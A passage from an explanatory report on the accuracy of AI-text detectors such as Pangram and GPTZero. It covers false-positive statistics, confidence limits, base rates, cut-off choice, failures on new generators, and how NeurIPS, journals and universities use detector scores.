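|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| The same abstracts after AI editing | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| New abstracts from the 2013–2015 articles | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| The same abstracts after AI editing | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstracts from the 2023–2025 articles | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Whether 64.4% is a good result depends on the rules. If authors may not use a model to edit their own prose, the flags are correct and 64.4% is the detector's sensitivity. If they may, the flags are errors and 64.4% is a false-positive rate.

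Whether a flag is correct depends on the rule being enforced, even if the detector never flags unaided writing. Suppose 1,000 people submit abstracts, of whom 600 had no AI help, 300 had a model edit their prose and 100 had a model write the whole abstract. At its rates for 2013–2015, Pangram would flag none of the first group, about 193 of the second and 97 of the third. All 290 flags would be correct under a ban on all AI help, but only about a third would be correct under a rule that allows editing.

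The researchers call the editing light and treat it as a stand-in for help that guidelines allow. That description is generous, because their prompt asked the model to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, without limiting it to grammar. After Pangram flagged many of its submissions, NeurIPS (2026), a leading AI conference, ran a narrower test before deciding which to reject. It had a language model proofread or lightly copy-edit ten passages from papers older than ChatGPT, and Pangram flagged none of the results. Ten passages are too few to settle the matter, but the extent of the rewriting probably explains much of the difference in results.

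### Old human texts and recent ones

The Notre Dame researchers note that the 14.9% and 8.9% rates for recent original abstracts are not false-positive rates, because some of those authors may have used AI. The rates also varied by field. Pangram flagged 2.1% of recent chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of recent theology abstracts, and the researchers warn institutions to expect more flags in the humanities and social sciences.

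Neither detector flagged any of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–2015, which suggests that the detectors do not simply mistake theologians' ordinary prose for a machine's. Theologians may have used AI more than chemists did, or their own writing may have changed. The study's data cannot show which, so a validation also needs recent texts of verified origin, such as essays people wrote under supervision.

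Testing a detector on old texts can also misstate its false-positive rate. In late 2022, the science writer Janelle Shane gave a detector a passage from her 2019 book, and it reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written it. As the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026), language models tend to find text from their own training data unusually predictable, and many detectors treat predictability as a sign of AI. Testing such a detector on published books would therefore exaggerate its false-positive rate. If the detector's makers had used the same books as human examples, the test would instead understate the rate. Unpublished texts, such as the admissions essays, avoid both problems.

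### How many texts a clean result needs

A test with no false flags does not establish a false-positive rate of zero. If the true rate is p and the texts are independent, the probability that n human texts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

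If a detector flags none of 300 human-written texts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is just under 1%. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in 100 would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of flagging none of the 300. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would require about 3,000 human-written texts with no false flags.

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for Pangram and GPTZero after testing each on 200 human texts, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The 306 abstracts from 2013–2015 lower that limit to 1.0%, and Jabarian and Imas's 1,992 passages lower it to 0.15% for Pangram. The limit is higher for any subgroup because it contains fewer texts. It is 4% for the 74 older theology abstracts, so a tester who wants to report errors by group must collect several hundred texts from each group.

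All these limits assume independent texts, meaning that an error on one does not make an error on another more likely. Texts from the same source are usually not independent. If a detector responds to a person's style, it may flag most of what that person writes or none of it. If 30 students each write ten essays and the detector always gives the same result for all of a student's essays, a test with no errors amounts to only 30 independent observations, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%.

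Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its audit, which used five passages from each author. The limit for Pangram and GPTZero would be 0.6% if all 495 passages were independent, and 3.0% if passages by the same author always received the same verdict. The correct limit is probably between the two. The same reasoning applies to schools, journals and websites. Another thousand essays from one school would give a more precise rate for that school, but would reveal little about pupils elsewhere who answer different questions.

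Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it seems, because detectors can share the same errors. All seven detectors that Liang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged the same 18 of 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, their average false-positive rate of 61.3% would have led us to expect all seven to flag about 3 essays at most. An editor who runs a suspicious text through several detectors may be repeating much the same test.

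### What a flag is worth

Someone who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on the detector's error rates and also on the base rate, the share of machine-written texts among those the detector checks. With sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

share of flags that are right = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

If a detector with a sensitivity of 95% checks 1,000 texts, of which 100 are machine-written, it catches 95 of the 100. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human-written texts, so 95 of its 104 flags (91%) are correct. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it flags 45 human-written texts, and only 95 of its 140 flags (68%) are correct.

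| Machine-written texts | Flags that are right at a 0.1% false-positive rate | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 49% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 91% | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

The false-positive rate per text also understates the risk to a person who submits several texts. If each essay has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, about 4.9% of honest applicants who submit five essays would have at least one flagged. If errors cluster by writer, fewer honest applicants would be flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly.

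*Heads we win, tails you lose*, a paper against the use of detectors in education, argues that their scores cannot satisfy the balance of probabilities, the standard under which an accusation must be more likely true than false. The formula suggests that this depends on the detector's error rates and the share of texts that are machine-written. With a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag is more likely right than wrong once slightly more than 1% of texts are machine-written. But in a hearing about one student, the relevant false-positive rate is the one for writers like that student. If that rate were 23.1%, as Plagramme's was on the TOEFL essays, the share of machine-written texts would have to exceed about 20% at the same sensitivity. Few institutions are likely to know that share, or the false-positive rate for similar writers, well enough to tell whether a flag meets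 the standard.

The same paper objects that nobody can test a detector in real conditions, because the true origin of the texts is unknown. This is true of current submissions, and is a good reason to distrust any accuracy figure based on them. Old essays from the same institution avoid much of this problem when measuring false positives. There is no equivalent for measuring sensitivity, since testers have to produce the machine texts themselves and guess how students would have prompted the model.

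### Choosing the cut-off

A detector can look much more accurate when testers choose its cut-off after seeing the results. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4 at a cut-off of 0.5. They also calculated, for each genre, the cut-off that gave the largest difference between sensitivity and false-positive rate on the same passages. With those cut-offs, the detector missed at most 4.4% of Claude Opus 4's passages in any genre. The best cut-off was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés. A user would have to know these values in advance, and they might not suit another collection of novels.

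The researchers propose that institutions first set a policy cap, the highest false-positive rate they will accept, and then adjust each detector's cut-off to meet it. This makes detectors with different scales comparable and forces an institution to decide how many false accusations it will tolerate. The sample must be large enough to test the cap. One of their caps was 0.01%, but a single error in 1,992 texts is 0.05%, so meeting that cap showed only that a detector made no errors in this sample.

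It is also safer to set the cut-off on one set of human texts and check it on another. Nakajima and Mizuno set theirs to flag 1% of a separate group of human abstracts. Their detector trained on rewrites from all 23 model versions then flagged 0.8% of human abstracts it had not seen.

### When a new generator appears

A detector's cut-off can keep its false-positive rate steady even when its sensitivity falls sharply. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors only on text from a company's earlier models and tested them on rewrites by its next model. In 18 of 20 cases, the detectors still caught at least 85% of the rewrites, but they caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. If 100 of 1,000 texts came from Muse-Glimmer and people wrote the rest, a detector with that sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would catch about 4 of the machine texts and wrongly flag 9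 of the human ones. Only about 30% of its flags would be right.

All the rewrites used the same originals and prompts, so a change of topic or source cannot explain these failures. The detectors had learned real traces of machine writing, but those traces were specific to particular models. Detectors trained on the three latest OpenAI models also failed on an older one, catching at most 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-4. Developers who update a detector therefore have to retest it on old generators, since texts by those models are still in circulation.

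The detector trained on all 23 versions still missed 34% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, so adding more training data did not fully solve the problem. Running 23 separate detectors, one for each version, and flagging a text if any of them did caught nearly everything. But this wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, even though each detector alone flagged about 1%. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%.

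Differences in word frequency may give testers some warning that a detector will do badly on a new model. The more two models differed in how often they used each word, the worse a detector trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer departed most from their nearest predecessors. An institution could compare word frequencies in a sample from each new model with those of earlier models and run the full test when they differ sharply, although two large failures are little evidence for choosing a threshold.

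Detectors also change. Nakajima and Mizuno, Epoch AI and NeurIPS all tested version 3.3.2 of Pangram, which the company retired on 30 September 2026. Their results are good evidence about that version but only suggestive about its successor. The University of Kentucky warns its teachers that detectors' effectiveness often changes in much less than a semester.

### How institutions use detector scores

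NeurIPS used Pangram in 2026 to screen its position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. Its rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. It rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of submissions, and asked for proof that another 123 had followed the rules.

The organisers followed parts of the plan above. They defined which uses of AI broke the rules and checked the detector on 159 papers from a similar conference held before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged less than half of the passages in each of those papers. However, the organisers did not fix their settings beforehand. With Pangram's usual passages of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of submissions had at least 90% of their passages flagged. That share fell to 12.7% when the organisers switched to passages of about 100 words. The change spared many authors, but the published check on older papers used the longer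 passages.

In some cases the organisers considered more than the score. They could reject a paper that scored 50% if its authors had declared no AI use or made no declaration. Authors whose papers scored between 80% and 90% could usually appeal by supplying a version history that showed the text before and after AI editing. Authors whose papers scored 90% or more normally could not appeal. Given the audits, it is unlikely that many of these papers were written entirely by humans. Any errors are more likely to be papers whose authors had a model heavily rework their own prose, a use the organisers classed as borderline.

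According to Nakajima and Mizuno, the journal *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions. Universities seem more hesitant. In *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), a university committee advises against adopting detectors or treating their output as evidence of misconduct. MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026) reports that Turnitin tells teachers not to base disciplinary decisions on its results alone and hides exact scores between 1% and 19%.

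The same article describes a review of 90 studies from 2020 to 2026, published in the journal *Discover Education* on 17 October 2026. The review reportedly found that detectors had flagged assignments written by humans and that results differed considerably between detectors. The article links to a company that offers a detector, so it is not an ideal source. The review also combines detectors from before ChatGPT with current ones, so its overall finding cannot supply an error rate for any of them. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, from the British higher education think tank HEPI, likewise concludes that there is no universal accuracy figure.

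In publishing, a writer can lose work over a detector's flag without being formally accused. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that a prospective client said several detectors had flagged her sample, which she had written herself. The client hired someone else, but gave experience and fit as the reasons. McGraw now avoids dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas, so that her writing looks less like a machine's. If many writers do the same, human texts from before 2022 will be less representative of how people write now.

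The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, said in May 2026 that detectors create "an environment reminiscent of witch hunts". Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, had to close submissions temporarily in 2023 when their number doubled. He does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some could help overworked editors who check the results. He thinks editors should reject a suspicious story without accusing its author of submitting AI-written work.
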